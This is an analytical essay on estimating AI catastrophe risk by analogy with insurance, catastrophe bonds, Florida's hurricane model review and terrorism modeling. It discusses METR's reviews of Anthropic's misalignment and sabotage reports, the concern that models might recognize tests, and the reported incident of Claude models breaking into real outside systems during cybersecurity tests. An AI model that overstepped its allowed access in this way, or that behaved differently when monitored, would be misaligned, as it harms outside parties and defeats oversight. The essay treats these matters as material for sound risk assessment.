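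Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, published on October 26, 2026, also addresses the size of the loss. It warns that a catastrophic AI incident may be beyond what any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", can cover (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that, according to the filing, insurers may lack expertise as well as money. The company's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

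The filing gives no probability for such an incident, and companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Its account of a past loss is firmer evidence. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A developer's insurance can therefore fall short even for losses far smaller than a national disaster.

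Many of the people who describe this market also have a stake in it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm. In a report, he and colleagues from insurers, brokers and AI developers predict that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. An AI insurance firm gains if customers believe AI is dangerous enough to need insurance and predictable enough to insure. Established insurers gain from a government guarantee, so they have a reason to stress how large the losses could be.

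### Would an AI catastrophe bond reveal anything new?

The proposal from AI Frontiers would have AI developers issue catastrophe bonds themselves. It assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a charge of 4–6 times that amount, so developers would pay investors 10–14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million, the $50 million would support roughly $350–500 million of cover. The 2% is an assumption, so the 10–14% is not evidence about the risk. Daniel Reti, who co-wrote the proposal, also runs a startup that quantifies AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers profile.

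The best argument for such bonds is that they would pool private information. A security researcher might know that a safeguard is weak, and an insurer might have seen a run of unreported incidents. If the bond traded, each could profit by selling when the price looked too high or buying when it looked too low, and the price would come to reflect what both knew. They would have much less reason to share this information in a survey.

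Trout and colleagues reply that AI companies know far more than investors do, and that somebody would have to make a costly assessment of the risk before a bond could be issued. Investors would need a model before they could price the bond. This is a strong objection to using the first AI bonds as evidence. Insider-trading rules could also keep the developers' own staff, who are the best informed, out of the market. Later trading might still improve on the model a little if investors found specific mistakes in it.

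The market would be slow to correct a bad estimate. Suppose investors price a bond as if the annual chance of a total loss were 2%, when it is really 10%. They would still have a 73% chance of going three years without a loss, and if they did, they would probably conclude that their estimate was right.

The AI Frontiers proposal would give investors an independent index of each developer's safety practices, which would also determine part of what the developer pays. That could reward safer companies, but the part of the payment set by the index would add no information about risk beyond the index itself. According to the proposal, if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they didn't understand the trigger or already owned too many technology shares.

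The trigger for an AI catastrophe bond would be difficult to write. A trigger based on court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow. One based on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow a quick payout but might be met without any disaster. One based on total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which company was to blame. Each trigger would produce a price for a different event, and only the price for industry-wide losses would resemble a point on an exceedance curve.

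Trout and colleagues also suggest a mutual, an insurer that the AI developers would own together, as nuclear companies do. Its members could inspect one another and would know more than outside investors. But the few companies involved would agree on their own contributions and would want to keep them low, so the contributions would be a poor guide to the risk.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes setting a price without using a market. The government would charge developers a fee based on a survey of experts, including the developers. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that prove more common than respondents predicted, which encourages honesty when nobody knows the true answer. Honest experts can still be wrong, and the fee would contain no information beyond the survey.

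### Losses above the limit, and losses nobody could collect

An insurance price contains information only about losses up to the policy's limit, L. Ignoring the deductible, the expected payment each year for a single event is:

expected payment = ∫₀ᴸ P(loss > x) dx

The expected annual payment on cover for up to L per event is the area under the exceedance curve from zero to L. In the invented event table used earlier, cover for up to $10 billion per event has an expected payment of $0.36 billion a year. If the worst event cost $2 trillion instead of $200 billion, the average annual loss would rise from $0.75 billion to $2.55 billion, but the expected payment would not change.

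The price of cover for a narrow band of losses is more informative. In the same example, a policy that pays only for the part of a loss between $10 billion and $11 billion has an expected payment of about $6 million a year, which is $1 billion times the 0.6% annual rate of larger events. An analyst with prices for many such bands could subtract the charge for risk and draw much of the exceedance curve. The proposed AI bonds would stop at about $500 million, far below the low tens of billions of dollars that Trout and colleagues think private insurers could bear.

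Even the nuclear insurance market never priced the largest losses. According to McClure, early studies suggested that an accident could cost $1 billion or more, while private insurers offered $60 million of liability cover. Congress added $500 million of government cover for a very small fee and capped liability at the total. Today about $16.1 billion is available per accident, but most of it would come from payments that reactor owners would make after the accident. They pay no premium for that layer in advance, so there is no price from which to infer a probability.

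Catastrophe bond prices provide no evidence about the probability of human extinction. Suppose a bond paid out only if AI killed everyone. The buyer of the cover could never collect, and the investors would not survive to bear the loss. A rational buyer would pay nothing for it whether the annual chance was one in a million or one in ten. The same problem affects any disaster that destroys the courts, banks or governments needed to enforce the contract.

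Trout and colleagues suggest that insuring smaller disasters linked to extinction might help to control the larger risk. This could work if developers took more care in order to lower their premiums. But an analyst who wanted to estimate the probability of extinction from the price of insurance against a $10 billion loss would also need to know how often such losses lead to extinction, which can't be learned from insurance prices.

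## Backtests and outside review

The natural check on an estimated annual probability is a backtest, which compares a model's estimates with what later happened or with past data not used to fit the model. Weather forecasters can run one every day, but a backtest has very little statistical power for a loss that comes once a century. Catastrophe modelers therefore check the model's parts instead, and Florida requires them to let outside experts review those parts. AI developers have also begun to accept outside review, though on weaker terms.

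### What thirty quiet years show

Suppose a model gives a loss above $10 billion a 1% chance each year, and 30 years pass without one. If the model is right, the chance of seeing no such loss in 30 years is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If the true rate is twice as high, the chance is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now give the model's rate about a 58% chance. If at least one such loss had occurred, they should give it about a 36% chance. Neither result is a good reason to keep or reject the model.

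Telling the two rates apart reliably takes about 1,000 years of data. Over that period, the correct model's rate would produce 10 of these losses on average, and the doubled rate would produce 20. A tester who rejects the model after 16 or more losses will wrongly reject a correct one about 5% of the time and catch the doubled rate about 84% of the time. Fifty regions observed for 20 years also make 1,000 region-years, but a single busy hurricane season affects many regions at once, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent regions would. Pooling regions can also hide errors that cancel out, such as a rate that is too high in Texas and too low in Florida.

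Smaller losses are easier to test. A 1-in-5-year loss should occur in about 6 years out of 30. A tester who rejects the model when it occurs in 11 or more will detect a true rate twice the model's about 71% of the time, and will wrongly reject a correct model less than 3% of the time. But a model can pass this test and still be badly wrong about the tail. The two heavy-tailed curves compared earlier, with shapes of 0.5 and 1, are hard to tell apart on moderate losses but differ by a factor of about 25 on very large ones.

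### Checking the parts

Modelers have more data for testing each part of the model than for testing the whole. At the historical rate of about 1.5 hurricane landfalls a year in the United States, a century contains about 150, enough to estimate the average rate to within about 16%. Modelers can also compare the size, pressure and decay of simulated storms with measurements, and check vulnerability functions against insurance claims. But small errors in the parts can compound. If four factors that the model multiplies together are each 20% too high, the result is about twice the true figure, even though each factor might pass its own test. Separate tests also don't cover the links between parts, such as the chance that a storm that breaks the levees also stops the pumps.

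Modelers also replay past disasters. They feed in a real hurricane's track and winds, along with the buildings in its path, and compare the modeled loss with the claims. Like a loss estimate made just after landfall, a replay can't test the model's estimate of how often such storms occur. It is a fair test of the rest of the model only if the modelers didn't use the same claims to build it. RMS recalibrated its model after Katrina, so a close match with that storm's losses would now prove little. Modelers can run a better test by leaving one storm out, fitting the model to the others, and then predicting the losses from the one left out.

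A third check is to compare several firms' models. When their estimates differ by a factor of two, as the cyber models' 1-in-200-year losses do, at least one is far off. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because modelers share data and advisers. Jackson and colleagues still recommend keeping several AI risk models. They point out that two models can disagree about annual damage but rank safeguards in the same order, and ranking safeguards is a sensible use of the models. They also suggest averaging the models, as weather forecasters do, but this is harder because forecasters weight each model by its past accuracy and AI risk models have no track record yet.

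Finally, a sensitivity test changes one input and records how much the result changes. SaferAI's model of ransomware gangs estimates the harm at about $102 million a year. That estimate ranges from $36 million to $131 million when the chance of gaining administrator privileges is varied across its full range of 25% to 90%, and from $10 million to $410 million when the number of gangs is varied from 1 to 40. A modeler with money for one more study should therefore spend it on counting gangs. But a sensitivity test varies only what is already in the model, so it can't reveal a peril that modelers left out, as happened with the Thai floods.

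### Florida's hurricane commission

The fullest outside review of catastrophe models takes place in Florida. In 1995 the state's legislature decided that insurers needed reliable projections of hurricane losses to set fair home insurance premiums, so it created a panel of experts, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, to judge the models. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) contains 38 standards in six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computing. They cover how well a model replicates known hurricane losses, sensitivity and uncertainty analysis, and logical relationships to risk (a higher deductible, for example, should never raise the insurer's loss). Companies also fill in common forms, some about hypothetical hurricanes, so reviewers can compare results from different models.

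A company submits its documents for review, and the Commission lists what is missing and what looks unsound. A Professional Team of experts in meteorology, statistics, engineering, computing and actuarial science then examines the model at the company's offices. The company presents its trade secrets to the Commission in a closed meeting, and the commissioners then vote in public, by roll call, on each group of standards.

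Modeling companies refused to reveal their methods at public meetings, because competitors could attend or read the transcript. In 2005 the legislature exempted these trade secrets from the open-records and open-meetings laws, and since 2010 the Commission has had to record everything said in closed session. If a company withholds required information, the Commission won't vote on the relevant standards until the company provides it.

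State law also has rules meant to keep the reviewers independent. Commissioners may not contact the companies directly except during on-site visits, and Florida's hurricane catastrophe fund, a state body, pays the expenses. In 2007 the Commission rejected nearly all the changes to its standards that private modelers had suggested, according to a note by the law firm Colodny Fass, *Florida Commission On Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds 2-Day Meeting* (2007). The review also affects what companies sell, since the prospect of rejection led RMS to withdraw its five-year hurricane forecast.

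Even so, the Commission is sometimes short of experts. In November 2025, five of its 12 seats were vacant, including those reserved for a meteorologist and a statistician. The Professional Team had three meteorologists and two statisticians, but its members advise and don't vote.

Approval means less than the word suggests. The law calls for models that are "accurate or reliable" but defines neither term, so the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology wrote its own definitions. An accurate model is one that meets the standards, which does not necessarily mean that it "conforms exactly to known facts". A reliable model gives statistically similar results each time, without inherent or known bias, so a model with an unnoticed bias can qualify. Approval covers only one version of a model, for residential property in Florida. It also doesn't identify the best model, and six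 passed under the 2023 standards. An insurer may not adjust an approved model when it files its premiums, but it can presumably choose the one whose figures suit it.

Approval also doesn't mean that a model's users understand it. Green (2026), in *Cat losses topped $100 billion six years running. Who checks the models?*, writes that insurers and brokers still rely on third parties to explain model results. This is a weakness because many of the worst errors enter after the review, when an insurer runs its own data through the model. A company that can't explain its results is unlikely to notice that it has entered a casino barge as a building. The firms that could point out such an error often sell the model or advice about it.

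### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest AI counterpart is the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

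The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training, so the conclusion would need to be reassessed for a more capable model. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

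That last doubt raises the same problem as the hurricane model's 30 years without a loss. Suppose an assessment gives a result of "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. For someone who started at even odds, that result raises the probability of low risk to about 58%, as much as those years did for the hurricane model.

Jurkovic and colleagues had confidential access to Anthropic's internal report. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

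Anthropic makes its case through eight numbered claims, most of which use words like "unlikely" instead of probabilities. It considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. It supports this with four arguments, judging from each that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The arguments are based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Together they justify "very unlikely" only if they are largely independent. If several depend on the assumption that models can't recognize a test, the later ones may add little, as with safeguards that share a weakness. Anthropic lists this assumption among the report's limitations.

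METR had more access in its other reviews of Anthropic this year. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because people had used it for weeks without a major incident. But four weeks without a major incident rule out only rates above about 39 a year. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development (R&D). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November.

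| Review | What METR could see | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | Risk very low, but several supporting claims weak |
| May, automated R&D | Non-public materials | Report does not adequately support its conclusion |
| October, misalignment | The internal report only | Risk low, but report far from adequate |
| November, automated R&D | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Risk low, but models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

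More access did not mean that the public learned more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed. Outsiders in Florida can't see trade secrets either, but a statute defines what counts as a trade secret, and a company can't edit the Commission's findings.

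Preparing data for a reviewer can also expose mistakes before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff discovered while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

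The second scan found all four known incidents, but this is a weak backtest of Anthropic's ability to detect such incidents. A scan that catches half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, so the result shows with 95% confidence only that the scan catches more than about 47%. This bound also assumes that knowing about the four didn't help Anthropic design the scan. Reviewers could run a stronger test by planting 50 realistic fake incidents without telling the people who do the scanning.

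Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because it has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can revoke, and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Its published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it doesn't only tell the company what it wants to hear. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It can't stop Anthropic from using a model, whereas Florida's insurers can't base their premiums on a catastrophe model that the Commission has rejected.

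### What could count as validation

Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that it is too early to talk of auditing because AI companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. Florida's history partly answers this, because the legislature set up the Commission before there were any standards. The commissioners adopted their first standards about a year later and have revised them every year or two since. However, they could draw on decades of hurricane science, and reviewers of AI have much less to start from.

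European law has the same gap. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods for systemic risk modeling, but doesn't define those methods, and experts haven't agreed on what they are. A developer could submit a simulation, a survey of experts or an essay, and a regulator would have little basis for rejecting any of them. The EU needs a body that turns "state of the art" into a list of requirements and keeps the list up to date, as Florida has for "accurate or reliable".

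At Jackson and colleagues' workshop, 22 experts discussed what such requirements might be. They left open the main question of which standard of validation is both achievable and good enough when the outcomes that would test a model are the ones it is meant to prevent. One of their several partial answers was to check whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking shows that the model is coherent, but not that it is correct.

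Experiments on single steps are more promising. Researchers could run an uplift study on novice hackers and compare the result with the risk model's estimate. This tests the model only if they make the comparison before adding the new data to it. Suppose 20% of novices succeed without AI and the risk model predicts that 40% will succeed with it. If the researchers test 50 novices with AI and conclude that it helps if at least 16 succeed, they will detect the predicted effect about 90% of the time, with a 3% chance of a false positive. A study of 50 people can therefore test one step roughly as well as 1,000 years of losses would test a whole hurricane model.

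Workshop participants also favored a register of assumptions, which would list each input with its evidence and how confident the modelers are in it. Most wanted updates when new evidence appeared, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates. How much evidence a risk model needs would depend on its use. One that omits some dangers may be good enough for comparing two safeguards, but a regulator shouldn't use it to declare an AI system safe.

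### Florida-style rules that could start now

Regulators could adopt several of Florida's rules before there is a validated model of AI catastrophe. Each would require access that outside reviewers now get only in part or only with a company's consent.

| Florida's practice | AI version | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Companies answer common forms | Each developer estimates the harm from the same hypothetical incidents, in deaths and dollars | The calculations, with every assumption |
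| Modelers replicate known losses | Developers run their monitoring on past incidents and on ones that reviewers have planted | Transcripts, test settings and monitoring results |
| Experts inspect trade secrets on site | Reviewers question staff and read the unredacted evidence | Internal reports, logs and unreleased models |
| Approval covers one version | A finding lapses when a more capable model comes into use | Notice of new models, including those used only inside the company |
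| Commissioners vote in public | Reviewers publish their verdict without the developer's permission | A law or contract that removes the developer's veto |

Common forms would be the easiest place to begin. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which one team assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the four companies have already accepted a shared exercise. On-site access is also beginning. In a September 2026 statement quoted by Gyges, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. However, Anthropic could withdraw that commitment, whereas Florida's rules work because they are law.

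*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests a division of labor much like Florida's, in which developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Jackson and colleagues add that no organization should both sell services to a developer and audit it, and raise the idea of assigning evaluators at random so that a company couldn't choose a friendly one. They also want legal protection for developers who disclose a danger in good faith before they have fixed it.

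The timetable is the part of Florida's process that would fit AI worst. The Commission revises its standards every two years, and its reviews take months. METR's November verdict covered models from July 15, nearly four months earlier. If approval lapsed with each new version, many AI models would therefore be in use without a current review, unless developers had to wait for the reviewers or the reviewers examined only what had changed.

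## Limits in principle: adapting opponents, changing rates and model error

Some objections to estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe would remain even if outside reviewers had full access and worked quickly. Attackers react to defenses, for example, and the danger may grow faster than anyone can measure it. Modelers of terrorism and natural disasters have faced most of these objections before and have found replies to several.

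### Attackers who react

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers wanted models of terrorism, and AIR, EQECAT and RMS all introduced one in 2002, according to the magazine CFO. The modelers knew they couldn't simply copy their hurricane models. John Major, who studied terrorism with game theory, pointed out in Insurance Journal that year that a terrorist switches targets and techniques, whereas a storm doesn't change course because someone has built a seawall. Gordon Woo designed RMS's model on the assumption that al-Qaeda would choose the weapons and targets with the fewest obstacles. The first version covered about 1,500 American targets and 16 kinds of attack, Insurance Journal reported. When AIR put Washington, D.C., in its top risk tier, the city's chief insurance regulator complained that such models were inherently unreliable, according to Lyon's *Modelling the unthinkable*.

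Modelers still disagree about how to set the rates. *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) compares the technical documents of the three main models. Sunstone, which the broker Guy Carpenter owns, relies mostly on history. It scores each pairing of an attack type with a target type by adding up past attacks in the region, each weighted by its age. An attack counts as 0.65 if it happened in the last five years, 0.25 if it is five to ten years old, 0.08 if ten to 25, and 0.02 if older. One small bombing of a police station in 2018 and another in 1990 therefore give that pairing a score of 0.67. The scores determine each pairing's share of the region's attacks, and analysts can adjust each figure by up to 20%. AIR's model instead uses a Delphi panel of counterterrorism specialists, who estimate the resources, skill and chance of success at each step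 of a plot.

RMS counts foiled plots as well as successful attacks, which gives it much more data. *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk* reports that 30 major plots in the United States led to convictions in the decade after September 11, and adds the few that the authorities failed to stop. RMS's model gives larger plots a higher chance of discovery because every extra plotter has friends and relatives who might reveal the plot. RMS says its modeled frequency closely matches a count that allows for near misses, but this is a weak check because both figures draw on the same plots.

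The best-known criticism of fixed attack probabilities came from a committee of the National Research Council in 2008. The committee reviewed a model that the US Department of Homeland Security had used in 2006 to rank 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. Experts had given a probability for each step of an event tree, including the terrorists' choice of target and pathogen. The committee objected that such choices are not random events like earthquakes. It wrote that the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee also found mathematical errors and advised the department not to use the model for decisions until it had fixed them.

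In an invented example, an attack with pathogen A would kill 10,000 people and an attack with pathogen B would kill 8,000. Experts give a 70% chance that terrorists would choose A, so the expected toll is 9,400. The government then buys a vaccine that cuts the toll from A to 1,000. If the experts' probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls by two-thirds, to 3,100. But terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible, and who know about the vaccine, will switch from A to B, so the toll falls by only 20%, from 10,000 to 8,000.

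The fault in the department's method was that its probabilities did not change when the defenses did. Five members of the committee also argued, less convincingly, in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) that the method would have made the September 11 attacks look insignificant, because multiplying many small probabilities gives a tiny number. But a tiny probability for one exact plot isn't an error, since a modeler adds up the probabilities of thousands of plots.

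The committee proposed three replacements, which the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* compares. The simplest keeps the tree, but wherever the terrorists have a choice, it selects the option with the most expected damage. Another has three stages. The government chooses defenses d, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack a, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. The best choice of defenses is the one that achieves:

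minimum over d of the maximum over a of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a)]

A third proposal, from game theory, also allows for random variation in the consequences, but the committee did not know whether it would run fast enough on problems of realistic size. The three-stage model is deliberately cautious because it assumes that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. An attacker with other aims would do less.

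These replacements are a good way to judge which attack to expect, but they don't estimate how many attacks there will be. The committee told the department to delete the stage for attack frequency, calling it "a distracting embellishment". A government can choose between vaccines without knowing the frequency, but an analyst needs it to draw an exceedance curve. The analyst would have to combine the committee's approach with a count of attempts like RMS's, and the count would contribute most of the uncertainty.

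The same mistake is easy to make with AI safeguards. A developer that blocks 90% of malicious requests cuts attacks by less than 90% if the people it turns away can use another company's model. The objection doesn't apply to outages and honest mistakes, which involve no opponent. It would apply to loss of control if an AI system changed its behavior in response to monitoring.

### Risks that double every year

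An annual risk of 0.1% comes to about 0.5% over five years if it stays constant. If it doubles every year, the annual figures are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.6%, and the five-year risk is about 3.1%.

| Growth in the annual risk | Risk over 5 years | Risk over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 times a year | 1.3% | 10.8% |
| 2 times a year | 3.1% | 72% |

All three rows start with the same first-year risk, so a forecaster could not tell which row applies even from a perfect estimate for this year. Past averages also underestimate a growing rate. If attacks double every year, the average of the last five years is about a fifth of next year's number.

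Hurricane modelers face a milder version of this problem. To allow for a warmer climate, they can keep the same list of simulated storms and raise the annual rates of the strongest ones. If the true rate of major hurricanes rose by 1% a year, a two-year-old model would underestimate it by only about 2%, which is small compared with the model's other errors. Modelers therefore have time to refit, although refitting can add errors, as it did in RMS's five-year forecast for 2006–2010.

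AI changes much faster. At the pace that Trout and colleagues report, the tasks that AI agents can complete alone become eight times longer each year. Nobody knows how risk depends on task length, and better defenses could offset some of the growth. But if risk rose in proportion, an estimate would be too low by a factor of two after four months, which is about the gap between METR's November review and the models it covered.

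Trout and colleagues conclude that models fitted to past claims will always be out of date. They want insurers to set prices partly by testing each customer's AI system, much as cyber insurers can hire people to try to break into a network. A test describes the current system, but, as with SaferAI's benchmarks, nobody knows how the scores relate to losses.

There may be enough time to refit the parts of a model that cover frequent events, but not the parts that cover rare ones. Detecting that the rate of a 1-in-100-year loss has doubled takes about 1,000 years. For an incident that normally happens ten times a month, the same test takes one month. A modeler could therefore keep the early steps in a chain of events up to date, such as the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed. The last steps, from a serious incident to a catastrophe, would still depend on old evidence or guesswork.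 RMS's *Terrorism Modeling* (2018) describes a partial refit of this kind, in which the company changed the probabilities of different attack types but left the overall frequency unchanged in six countries.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A report that puts a risk at one in a million is really giving the risk on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as:

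P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose that the risk is one in a million if the argument is sound and 1% if it is flawed, and that the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million. More than 90% of that comes from the possibility of a flaw.

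A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they scrutinized all of them as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculation. The Japanese hazard map's failure off Tohoku was partly an error of theory. Calculation errors can be just as serious, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

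The most extreme case comes from particle physics. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a collider would cause a disaster. No one can be nearly that confident that a theory has no mistakes, so the figure is useful as a statement of what current physics implies but not as the probability of a disaster.

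When an estimate is close to zero, nearly every other value is higher. Ord and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is lower than the estimate. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%. A small chance of a flaw hardly changes estimates in between. In the example above, a stated risk of 10% would become about 9.99%.

No argument is certain, so the problem never goes away, but a second independent argument can shrink it. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk falls back to about one in a million. If both arguments instead depend on an assumption that has a 1-in-2,000 chance of being false, they are not independent, and the total is still about 6 in a million.

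The formula's main weakness is that somebody has to guess the risk in the case where the argument fails. For a stated risk of one in a million, the guesses determine almost the whole answer:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw | 1-in-100 chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 in a million | 11 in a million |
| 1% | 11 in a million | 101 in a million |
| 10% | 101 in a million | 1,001 in a million |

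The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a claimed risk is too low than for producing a better estimate. For example, David Thorstad's probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises gave a 0.00002% chance of catastrophe from AI systems that seek power. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is badly wrong and the risk is really Carlsmith's original 5%, the total risk is about 0.05%. That is 2,500 times Thorstad's figure, but it is still low, at a hundredth of Carlsmith's.

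Inputs can cause equally large errors even when everyone accepts the model. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on modified flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

### Records that only survivors can read

People can only observe a history in which humans have not gone extinct. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on past frequencies therefore systematically understate the probability of disasters that would leave no observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions.

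Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had made a similar argument. If intelligent life takes 4.6 billion years to appear, then all intelligent observers will look back on 4.6 billion years of survival, even if a typical planet loses all its life every thousand years. They got around this problem by using the date when Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most surviving observers should live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. Because Earth formed fairly late, they calculated that cosmic disasters sterilize a planet less than once in a billion years.

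Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is needed, because survival is itself evidence that the rate is low. To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of supervolcanic eruptions on some planet kill everyone. After 11 generations, the inhabitants find traces of exactly one eruption and wonder whether eruptions happen once every two generations or once every 11.

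| | One eruption every 2 generations | One eruption every 11 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

Given that the inhabitants survived, the single eruption favors the higher rate by about four to one, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues emphasize. But survival itself favors the lower rate by about 280 to one. Together they favor the lower rate by 72 to one, the same ratio as when a coin lands heads once in 11 tosses and the chance of heads is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

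A critic could object that people can't treat their survival as evidence, because they could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines an observer, safe on Mars, who watches Earth survive. That observer would clearly be right to conclude that deadly eruptions are rare, and people on Earth have the same information. Thomas has the better argument for a single planet with a known history. But if the universe holds a vast number of inhabited planets, some observers will survive whatever the rate, and philosophers disagree about what a survivor should infer from surviving.

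The answer matters little in practice for AI, because a few years of survival are weak evidence about the rate either way. The anthropic shadow also affects only estimates from past frequencies, not those from causal chains.

### When the average loss is infinite

The economist Martin Weitzman raised a different problem in a 2009 paper on climate change, with a result he called the dismal theorem. An analyst has only limited data for estimating how widely outcomes vary, and averaging over many possible widths turns a bell curve into a curve with a heavy tail. Weitzman also assumed, as economists often do, that each lost dollar hurts more as people get poorer, with no upper limit as their consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, the expected harm is infinite. Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost everything to remove even a tiny chance of ruin.

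Heavy tails can cause similar problems without any assumption about how much harm a given loss does. The table shows the average loss from events that cost at least $1 billion, when losses follow a power law and cannot exceed a set maximum.

| Shape of the tail | Average loss, maximum $100 billion | Average loss, maximum $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 1 | $5.6 billion | $12.5 billion |
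| 2 | $19 billion | $631 billion |

With a shape of 0.5, the maximum hardly affects the average. With a shape of 2, raising the maximum from $100 billion to $100 trillion makes the average 33 times as large, and with no maximum the average is infinite.

William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions. It disappears if the tail becomes thin enough at some point, or if the harm from losing everything is finite. Assuming finite harm is reasonable, since people accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits. But Weitzman pointed out that the expected harm then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit. The table shows the same dependence for dollar losses.

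*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that anyone could block almost any activity by claiming it might cause a large enough disaster. The paper answers that this isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". That is true of many public estimates, though not of Thorstad's.

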